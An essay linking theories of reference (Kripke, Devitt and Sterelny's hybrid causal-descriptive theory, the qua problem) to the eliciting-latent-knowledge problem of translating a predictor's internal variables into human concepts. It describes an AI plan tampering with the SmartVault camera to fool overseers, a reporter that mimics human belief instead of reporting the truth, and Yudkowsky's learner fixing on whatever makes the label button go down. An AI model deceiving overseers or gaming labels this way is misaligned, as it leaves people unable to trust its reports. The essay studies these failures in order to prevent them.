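# Hybrid causal-descriptive theories of reference as a standard for locating human concepts in a machine's world model

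## Theories of reference and the task of translating a machine's model

A theory of reference explains what makes a word stand for a particular individual, kind or property, which is called the word's referent. The referent of "Aristotle" is a certain Greek philosopher, and the referent of "gold" is a certain metal. Until the 1970s nearly every popular theory was a form of descriptivism, the view that a word refers to whatever fits the descriptions speakers associate with it. Saul Kripke, Keith Donnellan and Hilary Putnam then argued that what a word refers to depends mostly on its causal history. A hybrid theory combines the two. In the version that Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny adopted, whoever first attaches a word to something needs both perceptual contact with a sample and a true general description of it, such as "animal".

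A similar question has come up in AI research. An AI system that forecasts events may model the world in terms that people do not share. Asking it whether a diamond is still in a vault requires a way to connect the word "diamond" with the system's internal variables. A theory of reference could serve as a standard for that connection, since it is supposed to settle what the word stands for.

### Descriptivism and the arguments from ignorance and error

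Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell gave descriptivism its classical form. On their account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003), a speaker who uses the name N refers to an object x when the speaker thinks of N as the one and only F and x is in fact the one and only F. For "Gödel", the F might be "person who proved the incompleteness of arithmetic". Later descriptivists replaced the single description with a cluster. Kripke, in *Naming and Necessity*, compared the cluster theory to a vote. Each property the speaker attributes to the thing carries some weight, and the referent is the one object that has most of the weighted properties. If no single object wins the vote, the name has no referent.

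Some descriptivists hold that the description gives the meaning of the name, others only that it picks out the referent. Part of Kripke's case against descriptivism applies only to the stronger claim. Aristotle might never have gone into teaching, so "Aristotle" cannot simply mean "the teacher of Alexander". The arguments from ignorance and error also apply to the weaker claim, and Devitt (2021), in *Reflections on Naming and Necessity*, rates them about as close to a knock-down argument as philosophy gets.

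In cases of ignorance, speakers know too little to single out the person they name. Kripke observed that a passer-by asked who Richard Feynman is may answer "a physicist or something". That description fits thousands of people, yet the passer-by still uses "Feynman" to refer to Feynman. In cases of error, the description fits someone else. Many people know Giuseppe Peano only as the discoverer of certain axioms for the natural numbers, which Kripke had heard were really Richard Dedekind's. If a name referred to whoever fit the description, these people would be talking about Dedekind when they said "Peano", and their belief would be true. Kripke judges that they instead have a false belief about Peano. Devitt stresses that such cases are ordinary, and adds that experiments on how people use names, including one he co-wrote, have since confirmed these judgments.

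Words for kinds raise the same difficulty. Putnam pointed out that most people who use "elm" competently can neither give a description that fits only elms nor pick out an elm among other trees. He also imagined a planet, Twin Earth, with a liquid that looks and behaves like water but is not H2O. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021) reports that most philosophers of language have judged that this liquid is not water, although it fits everything ordinary speakers associate with the word. These cases don't refute every description theory of every word. Devitt allows that descriptivists may be right about "bachelor", because competent speakers perhaps all associate it with "adult unmarried male".

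Descriptivists have tried to repair their theory by choosing better descriptions. One candidate for "Gödel" is "the man to whom people commonly attribute the incompleteness proof". Kripke replied that this is circular, because if everyone in the community relied on that description alone, nobody's attribution would be about anyone. David Lewis, Frederick Kroon and Frank Jackson proposed a later repair, causal descriptivism, on which speakers associate a name N with "the entity standing in relation R to my current use of N", where R is whatever relation the rival causal theory specifies. Devitt objects that speakers would then have to know what R is, and even causal theorists can hardly claim to know that. He also objects that the description is redundant, because if the referent does stand in R to the name, R already explains the reference. The second objection is stronger, because it would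 hold even if every speaker knew what R was.

### Grounding and borrowing

The causal-historical theory has two parts, which Devitt describes as a theory of reference borrowing and a theory of grounding (quoted in Bianchi 2020, *Reference and Causal Chains*). Borrowing explains how people can use a word for something they have never encountered, and grounding explains how anyone comes to link a word to a thing at all.

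Kripke proposed that speakers borrow a name's reference from one another. Parents name a baby, they talk about the child to friends, and the name passes from speaker to speaker. Someone at the far end of the chain refers to Feynman even if they could not tell him from Murray Gell-Mann. Kripke required only that people who learn a name intend to use it with the same reference as those they learn it from. Somebody who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark does not meet this condition and has started a new name. Borrowers need the intention only when they learn the name. They need not remember their source, and Devitt argues that they need not even know that they borrowed the word.

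Speakers can also refer successfully when they are wrong about where they got a name. In one of Kripke's examples, a speaker picks up "Cicero" from people who are discussing the Roman orator, and later misremembers having heard it from Jones, who uses it for a German spy. The speaker still refers to the orator, because reference depends on the actual chain through which the name was passed on, whatever the speaker believes about it.

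A chain of borrowing starts with what Kripke called an initial baptism, in which a person either points at the thing or describes it. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier may have named Neptune by description, as the planet responsible for certain irregularities in the orbits of other planets, before anyone had seen it. Kripke did not explain how pointing works, but Devitt did with the notion of grounding. A grounding is the causal link between a person and an object when the object is the focus of that person's perception.

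A name can also be grounded more than once. "Madagascar" once named a portion of the African mainland, until Marco Polo mistakenly used it for the island. If only the first baptism counted, the name should still refer to the mainland. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Devitt's answer is that later perceptual encounters also ground a name, and the reference shifted once speakers had built up enough groundings in the island. The theory treats words for natural kinds in much the same way. People name a kind when they encounter samples of it, ground the word again in further samples, and pass it on in conversation.

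Bianchi notes that any utterance of a name lies at the end of many causal chains, one of which starts with the speaker, so a causal theorist has to say which chain determines what the name refers to. Even the right chain may not settle which kind of thing a term refers to, because the sample used to ground the term belongs to more than one kind. This is the qua problem, and it led Devitt to put a description back into his account of grounding.

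### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an imaginary security system called the SmartVault to pose the problem of translating a machine's model. The SmartVault is a building full of sensors and mechanical devices that protects a diamond from thieves. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot work the devices well enough to stop a sophisticated robbery, so an AI operates them. The AI's core is a predictor, a model that takes in camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show next. People judge which forecasts look good, and the AI searches for actions that lead to such forecasts.

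The danger is that a plan too complicated for people to follow might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after the real one is gone. The predicted video would show nothing wrong. But a model that predicts this video because of the tampering must represent the tampering somewhere in its internal state. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose adding a reporter, a second component that learns to answer human questions, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", from what the predictor has computed. The obvious way to train the reporter is on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, in the hope that it will also answer honestly in the hard ones.

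To make the problem precise, they suppose that both the predictor and the human reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first. For each variable the net gives the probability of its values given the values of its "parents", the variables whose arrows point to it. Multiplied together, these give the probability of any complete state of affairs:

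P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Suppose a small net has variables for whether the diamond is in the room, whether someone has tampered with the camera, and whether the camera shows a diamond. Arrows run from the first two variables to the third. Someone who sees a diamond on the screen can reason backwards through the net to work out how likely each explanation is. This backward reasoning is inference, and in a large net it can take an enormous amount of computation.

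The predictor in the SmartVault starts from the first part of the video and the planned actions, infers probabilities for everything else, and produces the second part of the video. The human sees both parts of the video and the actions, infers the values of the variables in the human net, and uses those values to answer questions. Christiano and colleagues concede that no real AI or person reasons so neatly. They use Bayes nets as a test case, arguing that a sound training method should still work if the predictor happens to work this way.

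### Translating the model or simulating the viewer

Christiano and colleagues want the reporter to be a direct translator. For each variable h in the human net, such as the location of the diamond, a direct translator applies some function f to p, the values of the predictor's variables, and answers questions using the result, h = f(p).

In their example, the human has a variable for where the diamond is, with possible values "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor instead has a variable for each position (x, y, z), whose value is whatever occupies that position. The function f searches the positions for the diamond and checks which of the human options covers its coordinates. If they are within the vault, the answer is "inside the SmartVault", regardless of what the camera shows.

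Training could also produce a human simulator. This reporter takes only the video and the actions from the predictor and computes what a person who saw them would believe. It reports the human net's probability for h given the first part of the video, the actions and the forecast second part. When tampering would fool a viewer, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe, while the direct translator reports that it is gone.

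These two reporters give the same answer and earn the same score whenever people label the situation correctly, so those labels can't be used to distinguish them. If the labellers make a mistake, the human simulator scores better because it copies the mistake.

The position example is easier than it looks because "diamond" is already one of the things the predictor can find at a position, so only the location needs translating. Christiano and colleagues also describe a version set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch between alive and dead by fixed rules. The predictor models individual cells. The people in this world see only totals of live cells over large blocks, from which they infer objects, such as one of size five that moves diagonally. Here f has to replace the object with a pattern of cells. The direct translator then adds up the probability of the histories in which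 that pattern appears at the right place and time. The right f is still obvious, but only because the example provides a precise pattern of cells for each object.

### Kinds of ontology mismatch

An ontology mismatch is a difference between the basic concepts that a machine and a human use to model the same world. In the most familiar kind, the machine's concepts are at a lower level. For example, people might use rigid bodies and fluids where the AI uses atoms and empty space, or the standard model of physics where the AI uses vibrating strings. Christiano and colleagues find such cases useful as simple examples but doubt that they will arise in practice.

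A machine may also model the world at a higher level than people do. For example, an AI might make long-range forecasts from alien principles about memes and sociology, without representing what any individual believes or wants. One could still derive forecasts about individuals from those principles. But the model would have no explicit variable for a person's beliefs that a reporter could use to answer questions about them, and training may then favour the human simulator.

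Christiano and colleagues worry most about a messy mismatch that fits neither description. For example, a model might mix rules of thumb about how to think with beliefs about the world, or it might reason directly over a web of correlations that captures real regularities but has no hierarchy of levels. Their evidence in 2021 was modest. Researchers could recognise some structures and computations inside large language models but could not make sense of much of the rest. They say the optimistic view, that AI systems think mostly in familiar concepts, is also plausible.

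A candidate variable is a variable of the predictor, or a function of several, that might correspond to a human word. How many candidates a translator can find depends on the kind of mismatch. If the machine works with atoms, there may be a great many candidates for "diamond", since slightly different ways of grouping the atoms give slightly different functions. In a messy model, it may be hard to find even one.

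### The correct mapping

*ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of this work, describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Much of the 2021 study therefore concerns training. One proposal penalises complicated reporters, on the theory that a human simulator has to contain an entire model of human reasoning while a direct translator needs only a sort of dictionary. This fails when the predictor is so large that the dictionary becomes more complicated than the model of human reasoning. Another proposal penalises slow reporters and has a similar problem.

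All such proposals assume that some mapping is the right one to learn. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that they have no precise way to specify what the translating functions should do, or even why such functions should exist. Informally, they suggest that the predictor's net makes good forecasts because it corresponds somehow to reality, and that the human net corresponds to reality too. A correct translation would go from the predictor's variables to reality, and from reality to the human variables. They consider a better philosophical account of this relationship one possible approach to the problem, though perhaps not a necessary one. They can do without it for now because the failures they study are flagrant, such as reporting that a diamond is in the room after a thief has taken it, which is false on any account of "diamond".

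Their remarks on particular words fit different theories of reference. For a predictor that reasons about quarks, they suggest telling the system that diamond is some configuration of quarks that is rare, hard and sparkly and occurs in the earth's mantle, and then searching for a function that fits. This is close to descriptivism and has the same problem that descriptivism has with "Peano". If some of those beliefs are false, or if another mineral fits them equally well, the search may return the wrong function or several functions.

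Christiano and colleagues discuss "miasma", the bad air that people once blamed for disease. Suppose the overseers of an AI believe that miasma causes flu, and ten guests fall ill after a party. The researchers would want the AI to report that miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern of illness that people attribute to miasma. If a poisoner had produced the same pattern, they would want the AI to report that there was no miasma. Here the cause of the pattern matters more than whether people's beliefs about it are true, although the researchers consider the case too unclear to use as a test.

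A theory of reference might explain when each of these treatments is right. It is relevant to which function of the predictor's variables, if any, a direct translator should apply when someone asks about a diamond. It would not make a reporter honest or affect whether training finds a direct translator or a human simulator.

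## What causal contact leaves undecided: the qua problem

Causal contact with a sample is the same whichever of its kinds or parts a new word is supposed to stand for. Sterelny drew attention to this difficulty in "Natural Kind Terms" (1983) and named it after the Latin *qua*, meaning "as". Jutronić (2019), in *The Qua Problem and the Proposed Solutions*, takes a definition from Devitt and Sterelny's textbook *Language and Reality* (1987, revised 1999), in which the problem is to find out what makes a term attach to the cause of a perceptual experience as a member of one kind rather than another.

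In Devitt and Sterelny's example, someone sees an echidna for the first time and introduces a word for its kind. According to the causal theory, the word now applies to everything of the same kind as the sample. But the animal belongs to several kinds, since it is an echidna, a monotreme (one of the small group of egg-laying mammals), a mammal and a vertebrate. If the word attaches to it as an echidna, it does not apply to a platypus. If the word attaches to it as a monotreme, it applies to a platypus but not to a kangaroo, and if it attaches to it as a vertebrate, it applies to a trout. The perceptual contact is the same in every case, so it can't determine which kind the word refers to.

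Devitt and Sterelny accept that the person meant echidnas, but they think this answer explains little. To mean echidnas, the person needs a thought that is about echidnas and not about monotremes, which raises the question of what makes the thought about one and not the other. The objection matters most to philosophers who, like Devitt and Sterelny, want to explain in terms of natural causes how words and thoughts come to be about anything.

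The problem arises only for grounding, but borrowing a word can't settle what its grounding left undetermined. If nothing determined whether the first users had named echidnas or monotremes, the word's reference would also be undetermined for those who learned it from them.

### The three forms

Papic (2024), in *Why the qua Problem has not Been Dissolved*, notes that the problem comes up at three points in Sterelny's 1983 paper.

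Causal contact alone doesn't settle whether a new word names an individual or a property. Someone who points at a cat and says a new word could be naming that cat or introducing a word for one of its properties, such as being a mammal, being soft or being orange. Adults usually make this clear through grammar, since "I dub you Felix" introduces a name and "I dub this a mammal" introduces a general term. But this works only because words like "you" and "a" already have settled uses.

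The distinction matters for the SmartVault if a thief replaces the diamond with another real diamond of the same size. If the owner's word stands for a kind of stone, there is still a diamond on the pedestal, but if it stands for that particular stone, the diamond is gone.

If the word does name an individual, causal contact still doesn't settle which one. Devitt's example is a cat called Nana. Whoever named her perceived only part of her, perhaps her face as she peered around a corner, and only briefly. Why does "Nana" refer to the whole cat rather than to her face or to a time-slice of her (the cat as she was during those few seconds)? If it referred to the time-slice, nobody could use the name the next day to say that Nana was asleep. Papic adds other candidates, including the cat minus her hair. Sterelny later asked why his concept of Mick Jagger was not a concept of Jagger's lips or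 voice.

W. V. Quine had used similar examples in 1960. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he imagined a speaker of an unknown language who says "Gavagai" when there are rabbits about. The word might refer to rabbits, to undetached parts of rabbits or to time-slices of rabbits, and Quine concluded that no fact determines which. Devitt and Sterelny think "Nana" does refer to the cat, so they need to explain what makes it do so.

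In the remaining form of the problem, it is unclear which kind a general term stands for, as with the echidna. Some of the candidate kinds are nested, since every echidna is a monotreme and every monotreme is a mammal. Others overlap only partly. Jutronić points out that a horse may also be a pet, but many horses are not pets and many pets are not horses. Even a word for a simple sensory quality can have several candidates. Sterelny asked whether the concept *red*, when a person first acquires it, stands for a colour, a shade of that colour or an intensity of light. He concluded that concepts free of the problem are "decidedly thin on the ground".

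### Why more samples do not settle it

Devitt's theory allows people to ground a word many times, which helps when they have attached it to different things, as with "Madagascar". It does not help when every sample belongs to the same several kinds. Let S be the set of all samples in which people have grounded a word. If the samples are the only constraint, the word may stand for any kind K that contains them all:

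S ⊆ K

The kinds in the example are nested:

echidnas ⊂ monotremes ⊂ mammals ⊂ vertebrates

Any set of echidnas is therefore also a set of monotremes, of mammals and of vertebrates, and adding more echidnas would not rule out any of these as what the word stands for. A more varied sample of echidnas rules out only candidates that are too narrow. If all the early samples were short-beaked echidnas, for example, a long-beaked one would show that the word does not stand for the short-beaked species alone.

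Negative examples can rule out the wider kinds. Someone who points at a platypus and says the word doesn't apply to it has ruled out monotremes, mammals and vertebrates. But this person must already be using the word for something narrower than monotremes, and the qua problem is to explain how the word came to have that narrower use. An AI system learning an established word is in a better position, because competent speakers can give it negative examples.

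Some candidate referents would remain even with unlimited negative examples. A scene contains a rabbit exactly when it contains undetached rabbit parts, so labels that mark whether a scene contains the referent of "gavagai" cannot distinguish the two.

If people apply an established word to a long run of echidnas, it is reasonable to guess that the word means echidna rather than vertebrate, since the run would be a strange coincidence if the word covered all vertebrates. If someone draws n samples at random, with replacement, from a kind with N members, the probability of any particular sequence is (1/N)ⁿ, which is far higher for a small kind than for a large one. But this reasoning assumes that the word already covers a definite range of things from which someone drew the samples. The first people to use a word name whatever they come across, and no such range exists yet.

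### Along the chain and at one point on it

The candidates so far are all located where the animal is. But light from the animal forms an image in the eye, the image leads to a belief, and the belief leads the person to say a word or attach a label. The light, the image and the belief are therefore also causes of the word or label. A theory on which a word refers to what causes people to use it has to explain why the word refers to the animal and not to one of these other causes.

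Causal contact therefore leaves a label's reference ambiguous in two ways. The label could refer to different points on the causal chain that leads from the object to the label, and even at a single point, one object belongs to both wide and narrow kinds.

Max Deutsch defends a purely causal theory on which a new word refers to the property of the sample that caused the speaker to introduce it. When Adam meets an elephant in a forest and says "I dub this an 'elephant'", Deutsch holds that he does so because the thing is an elephant and not because it is loud. Papic replies that Adam's perception of the animal is causally relevant too, since he would not have said it otherwise. Papic also argues that counting only the animal's properties assumes that something has already selected the animal as the sample. Even then, several of its properties would be relevant, since Adam would not have named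 it if it had been microscopic or on the other side of the globe.

Settling one direction does not settle the other. If we know that Adam's word is for something about the animal, it could still stand for elephants, mammals or large things. If we know that the word is as narrow as "elephant", it could still cover either elephants or whatever looks to Adam like an elephant.

In an AI system, these alternatives can be separate variables. The predictor in the SmartVault might represent the stone, the light reaching the camera, the recorded image and the belief a viewer will form. The human simulator answers from the variable for the viewer's belief.

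### The strawberry on the pedestal

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Look where I’m pointing, not at my finger*, works through an example of ambiguity along the chain. The designers of an AI want it to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of its webcam, and they try to teach it what a strawberry is by example. One person, User1, places various objects on the pedestal. Another, User2, watches and presses a button on seeing what looks like a strawberry there. A press marks the scene as a positive example. The labels come about through this chain:

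strawberry farm → strawberry → User1 takes the strawberry to the pedestal → strawberry is on the pedestal → User2 sees it → User2 classifies it as a strawberry → User2 presses the button

The designers want the AI to learn the concept of a strawberry on the pedestal. Yudkowsky lists other concepts that may separate the positive examples from the negative ones just as well, such as things that come from strawberry farms, things that cause User2 to think of a strawberry, and any chain of events that ends with the button going down. The table below compares the four concepts on some of Yudkowsky's cases and on one extra case, a strawberry from a garden.

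| Case | Label | A strawberry is on the pedestal | The object comes from a strawberry farm | User2 thinks it is a strawberry | Something makes the button go down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm strawberry | positive | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Scarf | negative | no | no | no | no |
| Garden strawberry | positive | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Realistic plastic strawberry | positive | no | no | yes | yes |
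| Scarf, but User2 slips and hits the button | positive | no | no | no | yes |
| Empty pedestal, and a small robot presses the button | positive | no | no | no | yes |

If the training examples are all like the first two rows, all four concepts fit every label. The garden strawberry counts against the farm concept, and the plastic strawberry and the slip count against the concept the designers want. Only the last column agrees with the label in every row.

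Yudkowsky argues that this generalizes beyond the example. A concept of a later link in the chain automatically reflects earlier links, because strawberries are among the things that make people press the button. But a concept of an earlier link can't reflect what happens later, such as User2 slipping on a banana peel. So a system that can understand the whole chain, and looks only for the concept that best predicts the labels, will settle on whatever makes the button go down.

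This conclusion depends on the system's abilities and on how it learns. A system that understands strawberries but not people may learn the intended concept first, and the problem would then appear only once it could model User2. Yudkowsky also thinks a learning algorithm might be designed to prefer a simple, direct relation between the object and the label that does not pass through a model of User2. But a capable system might get around this restriction, for example by describing the object in such complicated terms that the description amounts to a model of how User2 will react to it.

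The system can't resolve the ambiguity by experiment either. If it makes a plastic strawberry to find out whether that counts, User2 presses the button, and the result supports the wrong concept. Yudkowsky suggests the system could instead describe the alternatives to its users and ask which they meant. This avoids the misleading button press if the users understand the description.

The same example also contains an ambiguity at a single point on the chain, which Yudkowsky does not dwell on. If every strawberry in training was ripe and red, the labels also fit "ripe strawberry", and if the negative examples included no other red fruit, they fit "red fruit" too. User2 could settle this by pressing the button for an unripe strawberry and not for a raspberry. These reactions are good evidence because a competent speaker's judgements about clear cases are a guide to how widely a word applies.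 But following User2's reactions more closely worsens the ambiguity along the chain, since a plastic strawberry produces the same reaction as a real one. More or better labels may therefore reduce the first ambiguity while giving the system more reason to resolve the second wrongly.

### Whether the problem is spurious

A contributor to the 2020 collection of essays on Devitt's work argues that the qua problem is spurious for names, because people by default name only whole objects, a practice rooted in human psychology. On this view, someone who sees Nana's face around a corner and gives her a name has named the whole cat, without having to think of her under any description. The contributor considers words for natural kinds much more complex and allows that the problem may be genuine for them.

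The default is plausible, but people sometimes name parts of things. The same contributor suggests that a child who does this may be thinking of the parts as wholes. If so, what counts as a whole depends partly on how the speaker thinks of the thing, which is close to the descriptive element the argument was meant to avoid.

Devitt recalled struggling hard with the problem and wrote that "perhaps the problem is more for psychology than philosophy". Jutronić dates the remark to 2002, but it comes from a footnote in "Should Proper Names Still Seem So Problematic?", which Devitt's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists as a 2015 publication. The footnote concerns a narrow version of the problem, about what makes an object, rather than a spatial or temporal part of it, the focus of someone's perception. It does not address how "echidna" comes to stand for echidnas rather than monotremes.

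This narrow question still matters for Devitt's current account of names. Devitt (2025), in *The Semantic Reference of Proper Names*, holds that grounding fully fixes the reference of an ordinary name. For a phrase such as "that cat", he thinks the word "cat" also helps to determine the referent. If no description helps to ground "Nana", whatever makes the whole cat the focus of perception has to exclude her face and her time-slices.

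Jutronić agrees that the final answer will have to come from science and discusses a 1984 proposal by Penelope Maddy. Maddy drew on a theory that repeatedly seeing a triangle builds up groups of brain cells that respond to its corners, and later a larger group that responds to the whole figure. Whether a new word refers to triangles or to corners could then depend on which group is active when someone introduces it.

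The whole-object default is somewhat useful for choosing a mapping from a predictor's variables to human words. If the predictor represents only what occupies each position in space, a translator following the default would map "Nana" to a function that collects all the positions the cat occupies and follows her through time. The translator can apply this rule without knowing why people follow it. But the rule doesn't determine how broad a kind a general word refers to, and a reporter has to handle general words such as "diamond", "strawberry" and "robber" as well as names.

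Psychological findings could inform the translator's choice, but the translator would still have to make it. Evidence that people readily see echidnas as alike, and do not group them with platypuses, would be a reason to prefer the narrower variable. Evidence about perception alone would be less helpful in deciding which point on the causal chain a word refers to, because a good plastic strawberry has the same effect on the eye and brain as a real one. How people correct themselves is more informative. They stop calling the object a strawberry when they learn that it is plastic, which suggests that the word referred to the fruit all along and not to its appearance. Such evidence is unavailable when a predictor draws distinctions that no speaker has had occasion to consider.

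## How Devitt and Sterelny's hybrid theory fixes reference

Devitt and Sterelny answer the qua problem by letting the namer's thoughts settle what perceptual contact leaves open. In a passage of *Language and Reality* that Jutronić quotes, they suggest that a person who introduces a word "must, at some level, 'think of' the cause" of the experience under a general term, or sortal, such as "animal" or "material object". The theory is a hybrid because neither the sortal nor perception would be enough alone to fix reference.

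### From a glimpse to a word in common use

Suppose someone sees a cat's face come around a corner and decides to call the cat "Nana". Light from the cat reaches the person's eyes, and the cat becomes the focus of their perception. Many things contribute to this experience, including the cat's face, the colour of her fur, the lamp in the hallway and perhaps a flea on her ear.

The person also thinks of whatever they are seeing as an animal. This sortal excludes a face, a colour and a lamp. It also excludes a few seconds of a cat's life, at least as people ordinarily use the word "animal", and later points on the causal chain, such as the image in the person's eye. The flea is an animal, but it is not the focus of perception, so the name attaches to the cat.

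A word for a kind needs a further step, because the namer meets only a few samples and the word has to cover instances that nobody present has seen. Devitt and Sterelny hold that the word applies to everything with the same underlying nature as the samples. For gold, this nature is an atomic structure. For a species, Devitt argues that it consists at least partly of internal properties, probably mostly genetic ones. The namer doesn't need to know what the nature is. But an echidna shares one nature with other echidnas and another with all mammals, so the sortal also has to indicate which nature counts.

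Other people then borrow the word. Devitt now drops Kripke's requirement that they intend to preserve its reference. He describes borrowing as largely unconscious: hearing a competent speaker use a name gives the hearer an ability to use it too. Borrowers do not have to acquire the sortal along with the word.

### The hybrid rule

A complete theory of reference might take the form "*a* refers to *x* if and only if *a* stands in relation R to *x*", and Devitt, in *Should proper names still seem so problematic?*, offers one of this form for names. In the hybrid theory, R has two parts. For a name N that people introduced under the sortal F:

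N refers to x if and only if x caused the groundings of N, and F is true of x.

"Caused" is short for the perceptual link described above, since otherwise the flea would qualify. For a general word, the referent is a kind, which causes groundings through its members. If S is again the set of samples in which people have grounded the word:

N refers to the kind K if and only if S ⊆ K, and F is true of K.

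The word then applies to every member of K. The condition S ⊆ K alone left every kind from echidnas to vertebrates as a candidate. The sortal is supposed to reduce these to one, but the rule doesn't guarantee that it will. If F is true of several of the remaining kinds, the reference is still undetermined, and if F is true of none, the word fails to refer.

### An indefinite and tacit description

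In a descriptivist theory, the description has to single out the referent on its own. Devitt accepts that a few names work this way. "Jack the Ripper" refers to whoever committed certain murders, because the people who introduced the name had no perceptual link to the murderer. With "Nana", the description "animal" is enough, even though it fits billions of creatures, because perception has already narrowed the candidates. As Papic says, the thing named need not be the only one that satisfies the description, since causal contact also helps determine the referent. Devitt treats the pronoun "he" similarly. It implies that the referent is male and refers to a particular male because he is or was the focus of the speaker's perception.

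Such a description requires little knowledge. Papic imagines someone who introduces the word "platypus" without knowing what is distinctive about the animal, and even believes it is not a mammal. This mistake doesn't prevent the word from referring to the platypus if the sortal is "animal species", but if the sortal is "species of bird", nothing in the scene fits it. The namer might well think of the animal in both ways, so the theory needs to explain which thought serves as the sortal.

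The description may also be tacit. Reinikainen (2024), in *Defending the pure causal-historical theory of reference fixing for natural kind terms*, argues against hybrid theories but notes that they don't require the speaker to think of the description consciously. This makes the theory more realistic, because few people who name a cat consciously think that she is an animal. It also makes the theory harder to apply, because someone translating the word into a predictor's variables would have to infer the sortal from indirect evidence, such as what leads speakers to stop applying the word to something.

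### What borrowers need to know

Devitt and Sterelny apply the requirement only to people who ground a word, so someone who can't pick out an elm can still borrow "elm". They also point out that people long thought whales were fish, yet still referred to whales.

The whale example is harder for the theory to explain than it looks. Many people who thought whales were fish were sailors who saw them, and Devitt counts each use of a word in the presence of its referent as another grounding. If the sailors' sortal was "fish", these groundings failed. Devitt and Sterelny therefore need the sortal to have been broader, such as "animal", even though the sailors believed that whales were both.

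Words for artefacts work differently. According to Jutronić, Devitt and Sterelny think that the experts who fix the reference of "pencil" must associate an appropriate description with it, and that a person who was completely mistaken about pencils could not use the word to refer to them. In Devitt's view, a person can perhaps acquire "sloop" without knowing that a sloop has a single mast with a mainsail and a jib, but perhaps not without associating the word with "boat". He finds that people have no strong intuitions about whether anyone can borrow "boat" itself, and calls for evidence from usage. The hybrid rule therefore fits "diamond" better than "camera" or "vault", whose reference may depend mostly on the description.

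### A true and non-trivial description

Reinikainen reduces the many versions of the hybrid theory to two conditions on the description that accompanies a grounding. The description must be true of the thing or kind named, and it must be non-trivial, meaning that it rules out some other description. A description is less trivial the more it rules out.

"That thing" is true of anything, so it meets the first condition and fails the second. Someone who sees a tiger and says "let that thing be called a 'tiger'" has not ruled out naming its stripes, its shape or the class of mammals instead. Reinikainen considers "that material thing" a borderline case, because it is hard to say what non-material things the phrase is supposed to exclude, and it still does not rule out the stripes or the shape. The same problem arises for "material object", one of the two sortals Devitt and Sterelny suggest, because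 a cat's face is arguably a material object too.

"That animal" rules out the tiger's stripes and shape as the referent, but it doesn't settle whether the speaker is naming this one tiger or a kind. If the grammar shows that the word names a kind, it could still refer to tigers, cats in general, mammals or vertebrates, because each is a kind of animal.

"That animal species" excludes mammals, because mammals are not a species. The rule needs both a category ("animal") and a level of classification ("species"). In the standard classification, every animal belongs to exactly one species, one family, one order and one class, so once the namer has fixed the level, a single sample is enough to determine the kind.

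The level has to be the right one, however, and "species" is wrong for Devitt and Sterelny's own example. There are four living species of echidna, which together make up a family. If the first person to use the word had met only the short-beaked species, the result would depend on the sortal as follows:

| Sortal | What the word would stand for |
|---|---|
| animal species | short-beaked echidnas |
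| animal family | all echidnas |
| animal order | monotremes |
| animal class | mammals |

If people had grounded the word in both short-beaked and long-beaked echidnas, "animal species" would yield no referent, since no species contains all the samples. Most people who name animals don't know about taxonomic families and orders, so they would need some everyday equivalent, perhaps a sense of how alike two animals must be to count as the same sort. This could be tacit, but it would have to be definite enough to pick out echidnas rather than all monotremes.

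A more specific sortal leaves fewer candidates but is more likely to be false of the thing being named. Yang (2017), in *On Causal Theories of Proper Names*, describes a man who passes what he takes to be a black cat every day and gives it a name. Yang thinks the name refers to nothing if the thing is a flowerpot, but if it is a raccoon, the name seems to refer to the raccoon, which suggests that the relevant sortal was "animal" rather than "cat". Yang adds that Devitt acknowledged the question of how specific the sortal must be but did not answer it.

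### Many groundings and occasional mistakes

"Groundings" is plural in the rule because, in Devitt's account, a name usually has many, and each starts its own causal chain. One chain is enough for the name to refer. Additional chains from the same object don't change what it refers to, but they matter when somebody makes a mistake.

In an example of Kripke's, people see Smith raking leaves in the distance, mistake him for Jones, and say that Jones is raking leaves. Devitt distinguishes two causal processes here. The speaker's thought comes from seeing Smith, but the speaker also takes part in an established practice of using "Jones" for thoughts about Jones, so the name still refers to Jones. The mistake adds a causal chain that starts from Smith, but an occasional chain of this kind does not affect the reference. If the mistakes form a pattern, as they did with "Madagascar", the name's reference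 becomes indeterminate for a time and then changes.

Read strictly, the rule above does not allow for this. After the mistake, both Smith and Jones have caused a grounding of "Jones", and the sortal "person" is true of both. Similarly, if someone mistakes a leopard for a tiger, the leopard becomes a member of S. Tigers then no longer satisfy S ⊆ K, and the narrowest kind that does would include leopards. So "caused the groundings" has to mean that x caused the prevailing pattern of groundings, and for a kind, K only has to contain most of the samples. This makes the rule vague, since no set number of mistakes amounts to a pattern, but Devitt's period of indeterminacy already allows for cases with no definite answer.

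However often somebody mistakes a flowerpot for Nana, the hybrid rule keeps the name from becoming grounded in it, because a flowerpot does not fit the sortal "animal". Multiple grounding accommodates mistakes within the category, such as taking another cat for Nana.

In Yudkowsky's example of the strawberry on the pedestal, only "something makes the button go down" fitted every label. A learner that followed the hybrid rule would not have to fit them all, so it could disregard User2's one slip as an isolated mistake. If the sortal is "fruit", it could also disregard any number of plastic strawberries, as long as it could tell they were plastic.

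### Thomasson's application conditions

Thomasson (2008), in *Existence questions*, arrives at a similar theory while asking what makes it true that something exists. On this account, things of a kind exist if and only if the word for the kind refers, and the word refers if and only if its application conditions are fulfilled. These are rules for when the word does and does not apply, which speakers establish by using it in some situations, refusing to use it in others and correcting one another.

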